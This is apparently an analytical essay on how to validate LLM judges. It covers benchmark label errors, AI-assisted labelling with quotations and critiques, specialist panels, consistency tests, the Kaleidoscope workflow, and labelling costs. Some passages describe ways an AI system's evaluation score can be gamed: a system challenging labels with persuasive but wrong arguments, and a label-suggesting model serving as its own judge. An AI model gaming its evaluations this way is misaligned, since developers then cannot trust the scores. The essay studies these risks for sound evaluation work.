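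The rule lets a system correct a label that unfairly counts against it, but a persuasive wrong argument also raises its score. If 90.9% of the benchmark's labels are right, the other 9.1% could inflate one system's lead over another by up to 18.2 points, if the first system agreed with every wrong label and the second was right on all those items. The real distortion is probably far smaller, but the worst case exceeds the 14.3-point lead, and the scores alone cannot rule it out. Letting every system challenge the labels would make the procedure fairer, though errors that all the systems share would remain.

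Agreement among several models is not a safe reason to change a label either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for errors in the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An AI verifier then checked about 1,000 flagged questions against authoritative sources. It found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. In the rest, either the verifier was uncertain or both answers were wrong. A rater who deferred to the models would have replaced far more correct labels than wrong ones, and judges that shared the models' mistakes would have scored better against the new labels.

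### When preference is what the developer wants to measure

The main objection to replacing raw preference labels is that people's preferences are sometimes the right standard. If a developer wants to know which of two greetings users find friendlier, a rater cannot be wrong about which one she finds friendlier. Her answer may differ from other users' answers, but the developer can address that by asking more people.

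Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, criticise the usual idea of ground truth because it treats informative disagreement between people as noise. If 60% of users prefer a short reply and 40% a long one, a majority label records only "short". A judge that always picks the short reply would get a perfect score, although it ignores what 40% of users want. A better reference would be the 60:40 split, with the judge scored on how closely it predicts it.

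AI assistance could also change the preference the developer is trying to measure. An AI critic might say that a sympathetic reply wastes two sentences on comfort, and a rater who had preferred that reply might then switch to the other. Users will read the replies without the critic's comments, so the rater's first choice is the better guide to what they will like.

Raters can also choose inconsistently because the question is vague. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, had two annotators rate 108 answers on 14 qualities. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was well structured (κ = 0.666) but much less on whether it was specific or generic (κ = 0.317). On specificity, the best judge in their last round of experiments agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.336). A clearer definition of "specific" would probably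 improve these labels more than a critique would.

The objection is much weaker when an answer makes factual claims. Someone who prefers a confident answer about a drug dose would probably not prefer it if she knew the dose was wrong. The developer can learn from her raw preference what she likes on a first reading, but not whether the answer would serve her well. The developer can ask separately about tone, using raw labels, and accuracy, using assisted labels.

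Asking about each quality separately may not make the judgments fully independent. In the clinical study by Feng and colleagues, physicians rated accuracy separately from usefulness, completeness and two other qualities. All four AI systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may have been more accurate, but length may also have influenced the ratings.

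When a rater judges a question of value, such as whether an answer treats a political dispute fairly, a debate transcript can inform her about the facts but also persuade her to adopt one side's values. Without an independent standard, a developer cannot tell whether a changed label is better. This is a reason to help raters only with the factual parts and to record how people with different views judge the rest.

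### Answer keys, specialist panels and consistency tests

When a program or a proof can establish the correct answer, that answer is a better reference than either kind of human label. JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same difficult question, so a judge's choice is right or wrong regardless of which answer people prefer. This approach covers only tasks with checkable answers, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

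Answer keys need maintenance too, as the cybersecurity audit showed. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar audit of MedCalc-Bench, which tests clinical calculations based on patient notes. An AI agent reviewed each of the 1,047 test labels five times, looking up calculator definitions and guidelines as needed. It marked a label as a likely error only if at least four of the five runs found a clinically significant mistake. This rule saves physicians from reviewing many false alarms, but a wrong label passes if the agent misses the error in two or more runs. Physicians would have to check a random sample of the passed labels to estimate how many such errors remain.

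Specialist panels are another alternative. In a study by Feng and colleagues, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which answer. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each, which leaves little time to check two medical answers against the literature. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, but the study counted any two ratings within one step of each other on a five-point scale as agreement. Picking points at random would have produced 52% agreement. The study had no answer key, so it cannot show how often the physicians were right.

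Specialists are also hard to recruit. OpenEvidence, which ran the survey and made the clinical tool the physicians rated highest, emailed 12,000 physicians to get those 149. About half of the 149 already had accounts with the company, though its tool also came first among the rest. Specialists have the knowledge to judge an output but may lack the time to find the evidence, so a developer could give a specialist panel quotations instead of choosing between a panel and assisted labels.

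A more radical proposal is to assess judges without any human labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng and colleagues do this by testing whether a judge is consistent. They collect six answers to each of 650 questions and show the judge every pair in both orders. Their first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer when the order is swapped. A judge that always picks the first answer would be inconsistent on every pair.

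The second measure is the smallest number of a judge's choices that would have to change to put all six answers in a consistent order, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, at least one of those choices must be wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this number averaged 4.1 out of 30 choices on the harder questions. If the answers have a correct order, at least 14% of its choices were wrong.

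The method cannot detect a judge that makes the same mistake consistently. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, as would one that ranked every set of answers from worst to best. This is a realistic concern because three of the four models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges significantly favoured longer answers in both their datasets.

Consistency was nevertheless a good guide to accuracy among 13 existing models, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between inconsistency and error rate on 599 questions with known answers. This relationship could weaken if developers started training judges for consistency, and checking it requires a set of correct answers. Feng and colleagues also found that people were less consistent than the best models, but they showed the two orders of each pair to different people. The figures for people therefore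 include disagreement between individuals, while each model was compared only with itself.

### A procedure for collecting assisted labels

These objections suggest keeping the raw label and adding an assisted one. For example, an answer might include the sentence "Panama has run the Panama Canal since 1979."

1. Before labelling starts, the developer chooses an assistant from a different model family than any of the judges.
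2. The rater reads the answer without AI help, labels the sentence and states her confidence. She marks it accurate and is 70% sure. If the developer also wants her preference between two answers, she gives it now.
3. The labelling tool shows quotations with links to their sources but no verdict. One quotation says that the Canal Zone, the American-controlled strip of land around the canal, ceased to exist in 1979. Another says that the United States and Panama ran the canal jointly until the end of 1999.
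4. The tool shows a short critique for each side, and each critique has to point to a quotation. One critic argues that the sentence is right because the land passed to Panama in 1979. The other argues that it is wrong because Panama did not run the canal alone until 1999.
5. The rater gives a final label and names the passage that decided it. She changes her label to inaccurate, because the sentence is about who runs the canal and not who owns the land.
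6. Experts check a random sample of items without seeing the assistant's output, the raters' labels or the judges' verdicts.

Showing raters quotations has the most direct experimental support, although the gain was modest and faded with practice. Evidence is mixed on whether raters rely too much on the AI's help less often when they answer before seeing it. That first label is still worth collecting because it preserves the raw preference and lets the developer measure what the help changed.

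The critiques have the weakest evidence. Debates helped people judge stories they could not read, but two opposing outputs did not help the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, and none of the experiments tested critiques on raters who had already read good quotations. A developer could show critiques on a random half of the items and drop them if the expert check finds no improvement.

Asking raters for reasons is also an inference from other work. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' experiment could compare written reasons, but the experiment did not test what the reasons contributed. Reasons would at least help an auditor see whether a rater relied on a quotation or on a critic's claim. The case for choosing an unrelated assistant rests on the evidence on shared errors, which suggests that this choice will reduce those errors but not eliminate them.

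The expert check depends more on statistics than on experiments with raters. Features of the VeriScore audit worth copying include two independent annotators, a "cannot tell" option, and a limit of one claim per response, so that one bad answer cannot dominate the sample.

The sample may have to be large. For judges A and B in the earlier example, 200 verified items gave a standard error of about 2 points, so a 95% margin of 2 points would take roughly 800 items. More complicated scores can require many more. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audited labels that mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its most efficient method needed a median of 2,638 checks to estimate the score to within 2 points, and three other methods needed more than 10,000.

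### Project Kaleidoscope and the cost of labelling

Tan and colleagues, most of them at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built Kaleidoscope, a labelling workflow that organisations have already tried. It generates test questions for an application such as a human-resources chatbot, collects the application's answers and asks people to review some of them. Reviewers see a label suggested by a first-pass LLM judge, with the relevant claims highlighted. To discourage automatic acceptance, they have to choose a label themselves rather than simply approve the suggestion. Kaleidoscope then compares three candidate judges with the human labels and takes a majority vote of those that pass a threshold.

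Kaleidoscope differs from the procedure above mainly in that the reviewer sees a suggested verdict before she has formed her own. The workflow therefore records no raw label, and there is no way to measure how often the suggestion changed her mind. Having to select a label may slow her down, but she can still select the suggested one without checking it. Tan and colleagues also don't describe any rule against using the model that suggests labels as one of the judges. If it is used as both, its suggestions can raise its own score.

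The default threshold is low. A judge passes if its macro F1 is above 0.5. For each label, F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average across labels. With two equally common labels, a judge that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Participants in the three-week pilot reviewed about 40 outputs for four applications, or about ten each. On ten outputs with five of each label, a judge that tossed a coin would pass 38% of the time, and at least one of three such judges would pass 76% of the time. Rubrics that label each claim separately produce more data, and users can raise the threshold. Tan and colleagues describe it as a local quality check that does not guarantee a correct judge.

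The pilot tested whether people found the workflow useful but did not test whether it made labels more accurate. Five of the six participants who answered the questionnaire said the workflow helped them evaluate their applications more efficiently. The paper gives no figures for time or cost. Tan and colleagues warn that teams that evaluate often may skip human review and rely on the judges alone, and a longer procedure would make that more tempting.

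Other studies give some idea of the time that labelling takes.

| Task | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Fact-checking a sentence, first wave (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 minutes |
| Fact-checking a sentence, third wave (Jain and colleagues) | 4.6 minutes |
| Comparing two medical answers, physicians (Feng and colleagues) | 2.1 minutes |
| Comparing two general answers, graduate-level researchers (Feng and colleagues) | 7.3 minutes (easy) to 10.4 minutes (hard) |
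| Reviewing a program (McAleese and colleagues) | about 50 minutes |

The consistency test is far cheaper than any of these. A full run takes 19,500 judgments, which an inexpensive model can make in under an hour for less than $7. Feng and colleagues estimate that people would need about $82,000 and 100 days to make the same number of judgments on the harder questions. That works out to about $34 an hour, counting the 100 days as about 2,400 hours of round-the-clock work.

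At that rate, having three people label each of 1,000 difficult pairs of answers with help would take 770 hours and cost roughly $26,000, assuming the quotations and critiques add five minutes to the 10.4 minutes that a comparison takes. The same labels without help would take 520 hours and cost about $18,000. Showing the help only on the most doubtful 15% of pairs, about the share that Jain and colleagues sent to people, would bring the total to about $19,000. The expert check would cost extra, and specialists would probably charge more than $34 an hour.
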